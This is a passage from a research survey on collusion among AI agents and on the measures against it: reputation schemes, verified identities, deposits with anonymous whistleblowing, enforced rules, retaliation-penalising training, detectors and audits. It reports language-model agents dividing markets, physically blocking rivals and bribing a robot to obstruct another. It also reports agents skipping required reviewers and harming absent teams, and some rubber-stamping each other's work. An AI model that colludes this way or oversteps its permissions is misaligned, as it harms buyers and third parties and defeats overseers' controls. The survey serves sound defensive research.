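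Krishanamachari and Rajesh list false success reports as a threat and propose some defences. An agent can confirm how many calls it received, but two colluders would confirm each other's figures. The platform would also audit a random 1% to 5% of trading relationships in each period. A ring of five has 20 such relationships if each member hires every other for one type of task. At a rate of 1%, an audit would reach at least one of them in about 18% of periods and would have an 87% chance of doing so within ten periods. Auditing helps only if it checks the quality of the work. An audit that compares call records would find that the calls took place and miss the false success reports.

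### Reputation that costs money to fake

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) replaces ratings with payment records. To score an unfamiliar provider, a buyer checks whether other customers of the providers it already uses have paid the unfamiliar one. Each such chain of payments counts for no more than its smallest payment. Suppose the buyer has paid a familiar provider $4, and another customer has paid that provider $1 and the unfamiliar one $8. In the simplest version, this chain adds at most $1 to the unfamiliar provider's score.

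A cheat can move any amount between its own accounts at little cost, but to connect those accounts to the buyer, it has to spend real money with a provider the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fake provider's score can't exceed the amount spent this way, however many identities the cheat creates. *AgentValve* (2026) uses a similar limit to decide how much a client should risk paying an agent, so that extra identities can't raise the amount.

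Ramji and colleagues tested their method on 813 buyers in a real market for automated services. Under their method, putting a fake provider at the top of every buyer's list would cost $8,259, a fifth of what those buyers had spent in 90 days, compared with $358 under a simpler method that counts shared customers. The two methods predicted a buyer's next new provider about equally well, ranking it first for 22.8% and 23.2% of buyers.

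The protection is weaker for less ambitious attacks. Getting into every buyer's top 25 would cost $554, compared with $50 under the simpler method. A cheat that could use the services it bought would lose less than these amounts. The test measured whether buyers chose a provider, not whether the provider did good work. A buyer with no payment history gets no scores, and a new provider has no score until a customer with a suitable history pays it.

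### Should every agent have a verified owner?

Another approach is to stop owners from creating unlimited identities. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that no agent, including one created by another agent, should be able to enter a market without a permanent cryptographic identity linked to its owner's verified legal identity. Someone would then be accountable for each agent's actions, and an owner could not escape a bad record by starting again under a new name.

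The market could also limit how much each owner influences ratings, as Xiong and colleagues recommend. If P's owner also controls its three partners, the market can ignore their ratings, and P's average falls back to 4. This does not stop partners with different owners from trading praise under their real names. Ramji and colleagues point out that a credential certifies who an agent is, not how good its work is. Verification therefore defends well against Sybil attacks but only modestly against rings, although it makes repeat offenders easier to punish.

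Verification can be costly for newcomers. Suppose a fourth contractor must pay a verification fee of 20 to enter a market of three, and all four have a cost of 60. If everyone competed honestly at 65, the newcomer would earn an average of 1.25 per round and need 16 rounds to recover the fee. If it joined a ring bidding 100, it would earn an average of 10 per round and recover the fee in two. A fixed fee therefore discourages honest entrants more than colluding ones, and it protects an existing ring from outsiders who might undercut it.

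Other safeguards add to this burden. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit a stake before taking on high-consequence tasks, which small owners would find harder to afford. Krishanamachari and Rajesh would give new identities little influence at first, unless those identities have a stake or stronger verification. A market could reduce the burden by charging a low fee for verification and requiring stakes only for tasks where failure would be expensive.

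Permanent identities also reduce privacy. If anyone can look up an agent's owner, competitors can see whom a company hires and perhaps infer its plans. Customers may be reluctant to complain about a contractor they depend on if it can see who they are. Public identities could also help a bidding ring, because its members could see who had broken their agreement. The market could keep owners' names confidential and tell agents only whether two raters have the same owner. It would still hold a register linking every agent to a person or company, so owners would have to trust it not to misuse or leak that information.

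## What do anti-collusion measures do to the shared work?

Verifying owners can burden honest agents, and so can most other measures against collusion, because colluders and agents that share work usefully both rely on repeated dealings, private messages and stable partnerships. The studies that test these measures nearly always record how much collusion falls, but seldom record what happens to honest agents.

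### Five families of measures

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures that people use against cartels into five families and suggest how each could work on AI agents.

| Family | How it could work on agents | Useful cooperation it could suppress |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The operator cuts a colluder's reward, removes its tools or channels, or excludes it | Any coordination that a detector might mistake for collusion |
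| Leniency and whistleblowing | The first colluder to report its partners goes unpunished, and other agents earn bounties for reports | Proposals to share work, which the other agent might report |
| Monitoring and auditing | The operator logs messages, bids and memory, and overseer agents search the logs | Private messages that prevent duplicated work |
| Market design | Agents submit sealed bids, see less of one another's results and change partners often | Favours and reputations, which depend on recognising a partner |
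| Governance | Outsiders evaluate agents before full deployment, and the operator regularly retrains or reassigns them | Long partnerships, and entry by owners who can't afford the evaluation |

Idowu and colleagues test none of these measures, and they leave it to future research to measure the effects on legitimate cooperation.

Idowu and colleagues give the example of a sanction from Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), who penalised Q-learning programs that charged more than the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew, and Idowu and colleagues report no effect on honest sellers. Among contractors, the same rule could easily punish honest bidders instead of colluding ones. If A, B and C collude and all bid 100, none of them is above the average, so they pay no penalty. If three honest contractors with costs of 60, 70 and 75 bid 65, 75 and 80, the average is 73.3, and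 the two with higher costs pay a penalty. The rule may have worked in the simulation because it punished whichever program raised its price first.

Leniency gives colluders a reason to report one another. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel of truck makers to which it belonged. Idowu and colleagues suggest also paying other agents to report suspicious patterns, such as bid rotation, but warn that agents paid to watch others may neglect their own tasks. Someone could also claim a bounty for reporting the fair rota at 65, since it is a rotation too.

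Monitoring can restrict agents that did nothing wrong. In the double auctions run by Agrawal and colleagues, for example, the overseer's five-character message limit applied to every seller. One measure can also weaken another, since an agent that can hardly send messages may be unable to report a conspiracy.

Market design can sometimes break a ring without ending useful cooperation. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the market keeps a group together for the next round with probability r. Members can reward or punish past behaviour only if they meet again, so the effective discount factor is 0.9r. The ring that bids 100 needs an effective discount factor of at least 0.65, so it collapses if r is below about 0.72. Two agents exchanging favours that cost the giver 4 and save the recipient 10 need only 0.4, so they can continue until r falls below about 0.44. If each favour costs 7 instead,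 they need 0.7, and any reshuffling that breaks the ring also ends their exchange.

Making entry easier doesn't require separating partners. When Free Mobile became France's fourth mobile operator, the three incumbents launched the cheap brands they had previously avoided.

Riemer, Tosato and colleagues argue in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* that agents should have to be certified before they make market decisions. But a certificate earned in one market might not apply in another, because collusion depends on an agent's partners, instructions and information as well as its model. Idowu and colleagues report no measurements of how evaluating, retraining or reassigning agents affects honest agents' output or pay.

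### Deposits and paid informers

In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a form of whistleblowing on agents that act in the physical world, such as robots. Each agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins and gets it back when it leaves. The rules don't forbid collusion, but a colluder can report the plan and collect its partners' deposits.

The report is anonymous because it carries a ring signature, which proves that someone in a group signed it without revealing who. The reporter also pays a reporting deposit, and the manager then watches whether the accused agents behave as the reporter predicted. If they do, they lose their honesty deposits; otherwise, the reporter loses its deposit. Only the first valid report earns a reward, and only if it arrives before the collusion does any damage.

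The main simulation had ten agents, 1,000 tasks and 1,000 time steps. Each task paid 100, and both deposits were 1,000. Two to five agents colluded in one of two ways. In a resource monopoly, they gave way to one another and restricted the other agents' access to tasks. In spatial blocking, one of them physically obstructed the others. Liu and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Without collusion, the agents completed 70.5% of the tasks.

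| Colluders | Monopoly, no report | Blocking, no report | Either, after a valid report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.7% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| 5 | 73.5% | 72.3% | 70.5–70.6% |

An operator could not detect collusion from these completion rates. The monopoly raised output while moving income to the colluders. Blocking lowered output when the group of blockers was small. With four blockers, output was almost the same as with ten honest agents, and with five it rose above the honest level because the blockers completed so many tasks themselves. The average time to finish a task would also have been misleading, because it fell in every collusive condition, from 14.0 steps to between 11.6 and 13.8.

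Reporting restored the normal completion rate in every case. That rate was higher than when two or three agents were blocking, but 1.2 to 3 percentage points lower than under the monopoly. If the designer's objective were simply to complete tasks, *Colosseum*'s test would not count the monopoly as collusion. The monopoly harmed the agents that lost work, so an operator who stops it gives up some output for a fairer division of tasks.

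The researchers built one whistleblower into each of these conditions, so the 1,000 repetitions provide little evidence about whether agents would report collusion. In a separate test, they varied the deposit to measure the models' willingness to collude. At the least random setting, a deposit of 1,000 ended collusion by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it took 2,000 to end collusion by DeepSeek-V3.2. At the most random setting, it took a deposit of 3,000 to 4,000 to reduce collusion to near zero in all three models tested.

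The other parts of the scheme also affected collusion. In one comparison with a deposit of 1,000, removing anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate from 63% to 85%. In another, with a deposit of 500, removing the reward for reporting raised ChatGPT-5.4's rate from 53% to 67%.

Larger deposits burden honest agents. An honest agent earned about 7,000 in a run, so a deposit of 4,000 would tie up more than half of that. The paper's formal guarantee could require much more, because it sets the minimum deposit at half the number of tasks times an agent's profit per task. With 1,000 tasks and a payment of 100 for each, a deposit of 1,000 is enough only if the profit per task is no more than 2. The guarantee covers the extreme case of two colluders taking every task, so a smaller deposit may often work. But Liu and colleagues did not test whether deposits keep honest agents out.

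In further simulations, two agents made false accusations alongside the real whistleblower. The manager rejected every false report, completion stayed at 70.5%, and the false reporters ended up with about 6,000 instead of 7,000.

This result depends on the manager's judgement. Suppose a false reporter accuses k agents, each with a deposit D, and the manager wrongly believes it with probability ε. It gains kD if the manager believes it and loses D otherwise, so lying pays on average if

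ε > 1/(k + 1).

Falsely accusing one agent is profitable only if the manager is wrong more than half the time, but falsely accusing all nine others requires only a 10% error rate. Liu and colleagues' own formula contradicts their claim that a sufficiently large deposit deters false reports, because the reward for reporting grows in proportion to the deposit.

The study recorded completion and income, but not agents' willingness to share work. Its simulated agents picked tasks from a pool. The whistleblower, which had joined the conspiracy, earned more than an honest agent, so an agent might profit by drawing a trusting partner into a plan and then reporting the plan. Agents that expected such traps would have good reason to refuse even harmless proposals to divide work.

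This caution may have appeared in a demonstration with two robot arms and a small robot car. Without the scheme, one arm offered the car a share of its profit for blocking the other arm. With the scheme, the models avoided collusion and announced that they were not colluding, so that nobody would report them. Liu and colleagues don't say how many trials they ran or whether the robots also became less willing to help one another.

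### A written rule and an enforced one

Deposits give agents a financial reason not to collude. Instructing them not to collude would be cheaper, and *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared such instructions with automatic fines.

The experiment used a Cournot market, in which firms choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises. It follows an experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which two language-model firms divided two goods between them, each taking the one it could make more cheaply. With Lin and colleagues' demand and costs, each good would sell for about 63 if the firms competed, and for 70 if each firm had one good to itself and charged the monopoly price.

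In one condition there was no rule. In another, each firm's prompt contained a fixed text forbidding collusion and market division. In the enforced condition, a program looked for four warning signs in the firms' output:

- The firms changed their quantities in the same direction at the same time.
- Their quantities stayed unusually similar for several rounds.
- One firm dominated the output of a good.
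- A firm concentrated on one good.

The program first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and could finally suspend it. A firm that changed its behaviour could earn credits to reduce its fines. Each round, both firms' prompts included a notice explaining their status and how to recover from a penalty.

The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 by how much more specialised and concentrated production was than under competition. They did 90 runs per condition, spread over six combinations of models.

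| | No rule | Written rule | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (score 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Firms' average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The enforced rule lowered the score for every combination of models, but the written rule was unreliable. It lowered the average score of two Grok-4 Fast firms from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised that of two GPT-5 Mini firms from 2.93 to 3.60. With 15 runs each, some of this may be chance. An instruction not to collude worked much better on GPT-5 Mini in the pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, perhaps because the model classifies a high price as collusion more readily than a decision to specialise.

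The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fines and how much from the notices. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, penalties barely changed how much merchants lied until a note in the prompt pointed out the consequences. Fines may also do less once collusion has become a habit, since penalties in Cahyono's experiments often failed to end it, while letting complete logs through ended it.

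Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not include firms known to be competing honestly, so their study can't show how often the program would fine such firms. The program issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty. Some of the fall in profit came from the fines themselves, so it doesn't measure how much buyers saved. The firms also had no shared work that the program could have discouraged.

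Two of the warning signs could cause serious problems in task allocation, where specialising is often the best way to work. In the earlier example with three software tickets, the team does best when A takes the feature, because A has the right skills. The program's thresholds allow for some specialisation, based on what competing firms would do, but setting them for a team or market requires knowing every agent's costs. An operator who underestimated A's advantage might fine A for doing the job it does best.

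False alarms also raise the cost of enforcement. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that sanctions deter collusion if

(probability of a sanction) × (its size) ≥ (extra profit from colluding).

This leaves out the sanctions that honest agents receive by mistake. If p is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and S the fine, a contractor deciding whether to collude compares pS with fS, so the condition becomes

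(p − f) × S ≥ extra profit.

In the example, the ring raises each contractor's average profit from 1.67 to 13.33 per round. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the fine has to be about 13.7 to deter collusion. Mistaken fines then cost an honest contractor about 0.69 per round, or 41% of its profit. If the detector catches only half of collusive rounds, the fine has to rise to about 26, and mistaken fines cost an honest contractor 78% of its profit. Honest contractors might leave the market or raise their bids to cover the fines, which would make the buyer pay for part of the enforcement.

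### One seller that won't play along

A buyer could instead try to break a ring with a participant that ignores the ring's rules. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies what happens when one seller stops using its AI agent and a person sets its prices. It assumes that the person follows a no-regret strategy, which over many rounds earns on average almost as much as the best fixed price would have, given what the seller's rivals charged.

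In the model, N sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to supply. Prices run from 0 to 1, and the cheapest seller gets every sale. Before the person takes over, the agents' strategies are in equilibrium, so no seller can gain by changing only its own strategy. The other agents keep their strategies after the takeover.

The reasoning is simplest when the sellers earned equal profits before the switch:

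1. Together, the sellers can earn at most 1 per round, so each earned at most 1/N. Because their strategies were in equilibrium, the seller that switches still earns no more than 1/N.
2. If that seller had always charged p, it would have won whenever every rival charged more than p. Since it has no regret, p times the share of such rounds can't exceed 1/N.
3. The rivals' lowest price is therefore above p in at most 1/(Np) of the rounds. Adding this up over all values of p gives an average market price of at most

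(1 + ln N)/N.

One such seller holds prices down much more in a large market than in a small one. In the contractors' example, where the ring's price is 40 above cost, this limit allows an average price of about 88 with three contractors, 73 with ten and 67 with 24. Several no-regret sellers lower prices further. With M of them, the average price is at most about M/e^(M−1) on the scale from 0 to 1, whatever the other sellers do. That is 0.41 for three no-regret sellers and 0.09 for five.

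The result for a single seller holds, up to a constant factor, for any seller whose profit was no higher than the median, but if the most profitable seller switches instead, prices can stay close to the maximum. Prices can also stay that high with any number of sellers if the AI agents notice the switch and adapt to it, as language-model agents might. The model leaves out differences in cost and quality, which are common among tasks.

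With only two sellers, a similar strategy can even encourage high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that when one seller uses an algorithm with a stronger no-regret guarantee, its rival has a strong incentive to keep prices above the competitive level, and both sellers benefit. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* therefore stresses that both sellers must have almost no calibrated regret, since an audit of both would catch the one steering prices upwards.

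These results are mathematical, so they don't measure honest agents' output, pay or willingness to share work. But they imply that a seller gains nothing by leaving the original equilibrium, so the buyer might have to supply or pay the no-regret participant.

Such a participant would also disrupt useful cooperation. It would not keep waiting for its turn in the fair rota, and it would almost always refuse to do another agent a favour that cost it 4. It would refuse because, if the other agent's past actions are held fixed, never helping would always have earned it more, even when helping would have brought it a favour worth 10 in the next round.

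## Can detection and cooperation be designed together?

The threat of retaliation sustains both the ring of three contractors and the exchange in which agent A cleans B's data and B writes A's tests, so a measure that weakens retaliation puts both at risk. Foresight Institute's *Working Group 1*, a workshop group on preventing collusion between AI systems, listed disrupting desired cooperation as a possible downside. Idowu and colleagues warn that heavy sanctions could make agents too cautious to cooperate when it would help.

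### Training agents not to retaliate

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) presents CURB, a training method designed to discourage retaliation by Q-learning programs like those of Calvano and colleagues. A program that punishes price cuts has to act differently after a rival cuts its price than after the rival keeps its price up, and CURB penalises that difference.

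The measure of difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between each action's probability after a defection and its probability after cooperation. Suppose a seller always charges the high price after its rival does, but after the rival cuts its price, the seller charges the high price 30% of the time and a low one 70%. Both gaps are 0.7, so the distance is 0.7. A distance of 0 means that the seller ignores what its rival did, and 1 means that it never responds to defection and cooperation with the same action.

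In each round of training, the program receives

profit − λ × (total variation distance),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. CURB estimates the distance from the last 500 rounds and counts a rival's price as a defection if it is below the recent median. It also feeds the program false experience. Every 100 rounds, the program learns from five invented cases in which it undercut its rivals and nobody retaliated.

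The main test had two sellers, with 20 runs of three million rounds per condition. The table includes two rules from earlier research, under which a platform decides which seller to show customers. Those rules applied only during training. The competitive price is 1.47. The collusion index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit.

| Training | Prices of the two sellers | Collusion index |
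|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.81 and 1.82 | 0.88 |
| Platform selects by current price | 1.45 and 1.72 | 0.07 |
| Platform also considers past prices | 1.52 and 1.57 | 0.04 |
| CURB, λ = 0.2 | 1.47 and 1.47 | 0.003 |
| CURB, λ = 0.5 | 1.47 and 1.47 | 0.002 |

CURB needed both of its parts, because the penalty alone reduced collusion only partially and the invented experience alone barely changed it. With three sellers, a λ of 0.2 was too weak, but 0.5 brought the index close to zero. The method also worked in a market where firms choose quantities, and it substantially reduced collusion between programs that used neural networks instead of tables. When the researchers made one seller cut its price, an untreated rival also cut its price before both prices recovered, while a rival trained with the penalty did not react.

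These experiments are more convincing than the accompanying theorem, under which training can't end in an arrangement that depends on punishment if λ is large enough. The theorem covers only two sellers and requires λ to exceed the gap between the highest and lowest possible profit. In this market, that gap is about one monopoly profit, or twice the strongest penalty in the experiments.

The proof also seems to have a gap. Once a seller's behaviour has settled, CURB subtracts the same amount whatever price the seller charges next, so the same price still looks best. According to the proof, the seller would do better by giving up retaliation altogether. But a Q-learning program compares individual prices, not whole strategies, so it might never learn this.

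### The same score for a ring and a fair exchange

The total variation distance does not measure whether an agent's behaviour is harmful. The table applies it to contractors bidding for tasks and to agents exchanging favours.

| Behaviour | After cooperation | After defection | Distance | Harms the buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring member that always retaliates | bids 100 | bids 65 | 1 | yes |
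| Ring member that retaliates one time in four | bids 100 | bids 65 in 25% of cases | 0.25 | yes |
| Contractor that always bids 100 | bids 100 | bids 100 | 0 | yes, if its rivals do the same |
| Honest competitor | bids 65 | bids 65 | 0 | no |
| Tit-for-tat helper | helps | refuses | 1 | no |
| Helper that forgives one refusal in three | helps | refuses in 67% of cases | 0.67 | no |
| Unconditional helper | helps | helps | 0 | no |

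Tit-for-tat scores the same as the strictest ring member, and unconditional help scores the same as an unconditional bid of 100. Allowing a moderate distance wouldn't solve the problem, because with a discount factor of 0.9, the ring is stable if its members retaliate against about one undercut in five. A limit low enough to break the ring would also rule out both kinds of conditional helper in the table.

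Using CURB on agents that exchange favours would probably end many of the exchanges. An agent penalised for refusing selectively can avoid the penalty by always helping or never helping. If it always helps, its partner saves 4 by never returning the favour. The invented experience would make matters worse by teaching agents that refusing has no consequences. Sivachandran and Paleja did not test CURB in a game where cooperation is desirable.

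CURB may also have little effect on language-model agents that keep prices high without retaliating much, as the Gemini and Claude sellers did in Lee's markets.

### Whose losses count?

Sivachandran and Paleja define an arrangement as collusive only if punishment sustains it and it leaves some third party worse off than under competition. By this definition the ring is collusive, because it cuts the buyer's saving from 35 to 0, but the exchange of favours is not. The penalty itself does not depend on harm to third parties, but they suggest, without testing it, that a designer could make CURB target only harmful coordination by choosing what counts as a defection. In a task market, that might mean penalising retaliation against low bids but not against refused favours.

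*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) examines harm to third parties more directly. Its language-model agents worked on separate tasks in a shared code base. Each agent owned some files and was supposed to ask a reviewer for changes to anyone else's. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents changed their own files as a favour to a colleague in 58.8% of runs on a benchmark the researchers built and 95% on a more realistic one, although they had no shared reward. On the first benchmark's trap tasks, 43.7% of favours harmed an absent team, although there was always a safe way to make the change.

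The researchers describe three ways to control such favours. A ban on changes outside an agent's own task prevents all favours, including harmless ones. Feedback about damage leaves agents free to help but may steer them towards safer changes. A "guarded" rule allows a favour only if a check shows that nobody except its recipient will be worse off. Choudhury and colleagues prove that the guarded rule prevents harm if the check never passes a harmful change, but they present it as an ideal and did not test it.

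The guarded rule would need some changes to work in a task market. Its check compares the situation before and after an action, so a ring that has always bid 100 would pass, because its next bid leaves the buyer no worse off. The check would have to compare the outcome with honest competition instead, as in Sivachandran and Paleja's definition. It also counts everyone's losses, so it would stop A and B from pooling their tools and bidding 55, because C would lose work to their better offer. Finally, it evaluates each action alone, so it could allow two actions that are harmless separately but harmful together.

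### Agents that can't wait for a reward

Another approach is to use agents that can't sustain collusion because they don't look ahead. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) defines a broad class of such agents. A price is dominated if some other price would have earned more in almost every round so far. A domination-avoiding agent learns to almost never charge a dominated price.

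Their simplest market shows why this prevents collusion. Two sellers have no costs, and customers must buy from one of them. A seller that charges p while its rival charges q earns p/(1 + e^(p − q)). The competitive price is 2. The table shows what a seller earns if both sellers can charge only 2, 3, 4 or 5.

| Own price | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 3 | Rival charges 4 | Rival charges 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
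| 2 | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.76 | 1.91 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 2.19 | 2.64 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.08 | 2.00 | 2.92 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 1.34 | 2.50 |

The agents abandon the high prices one at a time:

1. Charging 4 earns more than charging 5 whatever the rival does, so both sellers stop charging 5.
2. Charging 4 was better than charging 3 only when the rival charged 5. Now that neither seller does, 3 always earns more than 4, and both sellers stop charging 4.
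3. Neither of the remaining prices always beats the other, so the sellers may keep using both 2 and 3.

Nisan and Zerah prove that in markets of this type, two domination-avoiding sellers end up within two price steps of the competitive price in almost every round. Many standard learning programs are domination-avoiding, and so is any program with almost no internal regret. Internal regret is essentially the calibrated regret that Hartline and colleagues propose to audit. Two sellers with only an ordinary no-regret guarantee can still settle on arbitrarily high prices if customers have no alternative.

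Q-learning programs collude because they take future profit into account as well as remembering earlier prices. They can therefore learn that a price cut raises profit now but leads to a price war later. Memory alone doesn't explain the collusion, because a domination-avoiding agent that keeps a separate record for each recent pair of prices is still domination-avoiding.

The proof doesn't apply directly to the three contractors. A losing bid earns nothing, so if a rival bids 65, bids of 95 and 100 earn the same and neither dominates the other. A ring whose members always bid 100 would still break down, because 95 would have earned more in every past round. But more complicated bidding patterns might survive.

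Domination-avoiding agents would also be poor partners. Like no-regret participants, they would almost never do a favour, because refusing always gives a higher payoff in that round. Nisan and Zerah note that spontaneous cooperation is highly desirable in areas such as navigation, network routing and resource allocation, but they leave open the question of how to design agents that cooperate when it is beneficial and not when it is harmful.

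Each contractor could use a domination-avoiding program for bids and a reciprocating one for favours. The bidding program would have to ignore how its bids affect future favours, because otherwise the ring could punish an undercutter by refusing to help it. Owners would have little reason to install the bidding program, since they earn more in a ring, so the market would have to require it, perhaps by auditing calibrated regret.

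### How accurate does a detector have to be?

Instead of changing how agents learn, an operator can leave them free to retaliate and fine them when a detector raises an alarm. Suppose each alarm costs every contractor F, and alarms go off in a share q of the ring's rounds and a share f of honest rounds. By the condition for deterrence given earlier, the ring is unprofitable if

(q − f)F > 35/3.

Honest work remains worthwhile only if fF is at most 5/3. Both conditions can hold only if q/f exceeds 8, the ratio of the ring's profit to the honest profit.

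If the false-alarm rate is 5%, honest contractors can bear a fine of at most 33.3. A detector that catches 20% of the ring's rounds would need a fine of 77.8 to deter the ring, which is more than honest contractors can bear. With a detector that catches 50%, any fine between about 26 and 33 works. These figures illustrate the trade-off in an invented market and are not estimates for a real one.

The condition is stricter than necessary for most contractors, because it makes the ring unprofitable even for those with unlimited patience. Adding the fines to the earlier stability condition shows that the ring breaks down if

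(q − f)F > 100/3 − 65/(3δ),

where δ is the discount factor. This assumes that an alarm is as likely when someone undercuts the ring as in its other rounds. The last column of the table combines fines with a measure from market design, giving each group an 80% chance of staying together for the next round. That lowers the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.72.

| Share of ring rounds with an alarm | Smallest fine, unlimited patience | Smallest fine, δ = 0.9 | Smallest fine, δ = 0.9 and reshuffling |
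|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 77.8 | 61.7 | 21.6 |
| 0.4 | 33.3 | 26.5 | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | 25.9 | 20.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.9 | 13.7 | 10.9 | 3.8 |

The weakest detector cannot break the ring on its own but can when combined with occasional reshuffling, so neither measure has to be strong enough alone. Under this combination, agents can still exchange favours that cost 4 and save 10, because that exchange needs a discount factor of only 0.4.

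The buyer can also manage with a less accurate detector by capping bids. If it refuses any bid above 75, a ring member earns at most 5 per round, and the required ratio of q to f falls from 8 to 3. The detector that catches 20% of ring rounds then works with a fine between about 22 and 33, even without reshuffling. Honest contractors bidding 65 lose nothing, but the buyer gets no bids if costs rise above 75.

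All of this depends on knowing the false-alarm rate, f. If a detector catches half of the ring's rounds, full deterrence is impossible when f is 6.25% or more. An operator that measured 5% on 1,000 independent honest rounds couldn't rule out a true rate of 6.25%, because the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. Lower rates are even harder to measure. To measure detection at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, Mohsin and Rahman enlarged their set of honest episodes to 3,894, but at that rate even the larger set allows only about four false alarms.

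An operator might instead estimate the normal alarm rate from the market itself. Yang and colleagues similarly use the sellers with the fewest complaints to estimate how often satisfied buyers complain by mistake. They note that this works only while nearly honest sellers are the largest group. In a market full of rings, an operator would mistake collusion for normal behaviour.

A single false-alarm rate also hides differences between honest groups. Two agents that exchange favours each gain 3 per round on average. With a fine of 26, they are better off not helping each other if the exchange raises their alarm rate by more than about 12 percentage points. One detector that Mohsin and Rahman tested flagged honest agents that coordinated privately 57 percentage points more often than agents with no special instructions. A fine based on that detector could end useful cooperation while having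 little effect on the average honest contractor.

### Audits instead of automatic penalties

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that a marketplace automatically suspend agents whose prices rise together, as a stock exchange halts trading. This would stop an overcharge quickly, but suspensions long enough to deter collusion could also shut out honest contractors. If alarms went off in 50% of a colluding ring's rounds and 5% of honest ones, each suspension would have to last more than 70 rounds for patient contractors to earn less by colluding than by competing. Honest contractors would then spend about 78% of their time suspended.

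Idowu and colleagues suggest escalating in stages, with closer scrutiny after a weak signal, restrictions such as limited communication after an audit finds stronger evidence, and sanctions only when confidence is high. The auditor can replay past episodes under different conditions, test some of the agents separately, or disrupt their messages to see whether they still coordinate. Idowu and colleagues also recommend some random audits, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

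An audit can make a weak detector usable. Suppose a detector raises alarms in 20% of the ring's rounds and 5% of honest rounds, and an audit upholds 90% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones. The market then sanctions 18% of the ring's rounds and 0.5% of honest rounds, a ratio of 36 to 1. A fine of about 67 is enough to deter even patient contractors, and it costs an honest contractor 0.33 per round on average, a fifth of its profit. Because the fine equals 40 rounds of honest profit, the market might have to collect it in advance, which would place the same burden on small owners as the honesty deposits.

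Audits cost money too. If each costs 50, an honest group costs the buyer 2.50 per round in audits, while a ring would cost it 35. Audits that deterred rings would be worthwhile if more than about 7% of groups would otherwise collude. Auditors would need evidence that the detector didn't use, such as records of the contractors' costs, because rechecking only the same bids would repeat the detector's mistakes about honest copies of one model.

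### Treating bids and favours differently

Contracts can sustain useful cooperation without retaliation, and they produced more cooperation than the other mechanisms Tewolde and colleagues tested. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language-model agents negotiate commitments in ordinary language before they move or trade, and a judge model writes the agreed terms into a structured contract. If the operator could read such contracts, it could check them for harm to third parties before they took effect. For example, it could approve an exchange of data cleaning for tests and reject a promise to bid at least 100.

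This would help most with expensive favours, such as those that cost 7 and save 10. Agents would otherwise stop exchanging these under any reshuffling that breaks the ring. If a contract makes an agent pay more than 7 for failing to return a favour, returning it is worthwhile even if the two agents never meet again, so the market can reshuffle agents often enough to break the ring.

Agents could also make commitments by showing each other their code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. Such programs can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, for example by cooperating only with programs that will cooperate in return. The classical theory assumes that each program sees the others' exact code, but companies often give outsiders only limited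 access to their models. Transparency between agents could also sustain collusion. If each colluder is tempted to report the others, keeping quiet is a form of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, which programs that can read each other could maintain.

Even with open contracts, a ring can keep its agreement on prices tacit. It could also disguise payments between members as payments for favours, which would make the ring easier to run because members would no longer have to take turns winning. To detect this, the operator would need to check that payments roughly match the cost of the favours, and owners might not want to share those details.

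A buyer can also protect the contractor that breaks the ring. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) that guarantees income to the first agent to cut its price, but only if the others cut theirs in response. In the example, the profit of a contractor that undercuts the ring would normally fall from 13.33 per round to 1.67. If the buyer makes up the difference, the contractor loses nothing by undercutting. The guarantee weakens retaliation against low bids without affecting retaliation against refused favours.

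In theory, the buyer never has to pay the guarantee, because agents abandon the high price as soon as it exists. In the example, though, a return to 65 could be retaliation or honest competition, so the buyer might have to pay 11.67 per round, which is still less than the 35 it saves. A greater danger is that agents stage a conspiracy to collect the guarantee. Idowu and colleagues raise this problem for leniency schemes, where agents might take turns colluding and reporting one another.

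### Rules that agents can follow

Some collusion has a cause that an operator can remove without restricting cooperation. In Cahyono's experiments, lifting the message limit let agents follow the rule about complete logs, which ended their unverified approvals.

Changing the rule can also make such approval legitimate. In another test, Cahyono took agents that had mostly rejected each other's work and told them they could now rely on a summary. They then accepted the work in 88 of their first 90 verdicts. The rule change is reasonable only if summaries are good enough to protect the user, so the operator has to decide whether the original rule was necessary.

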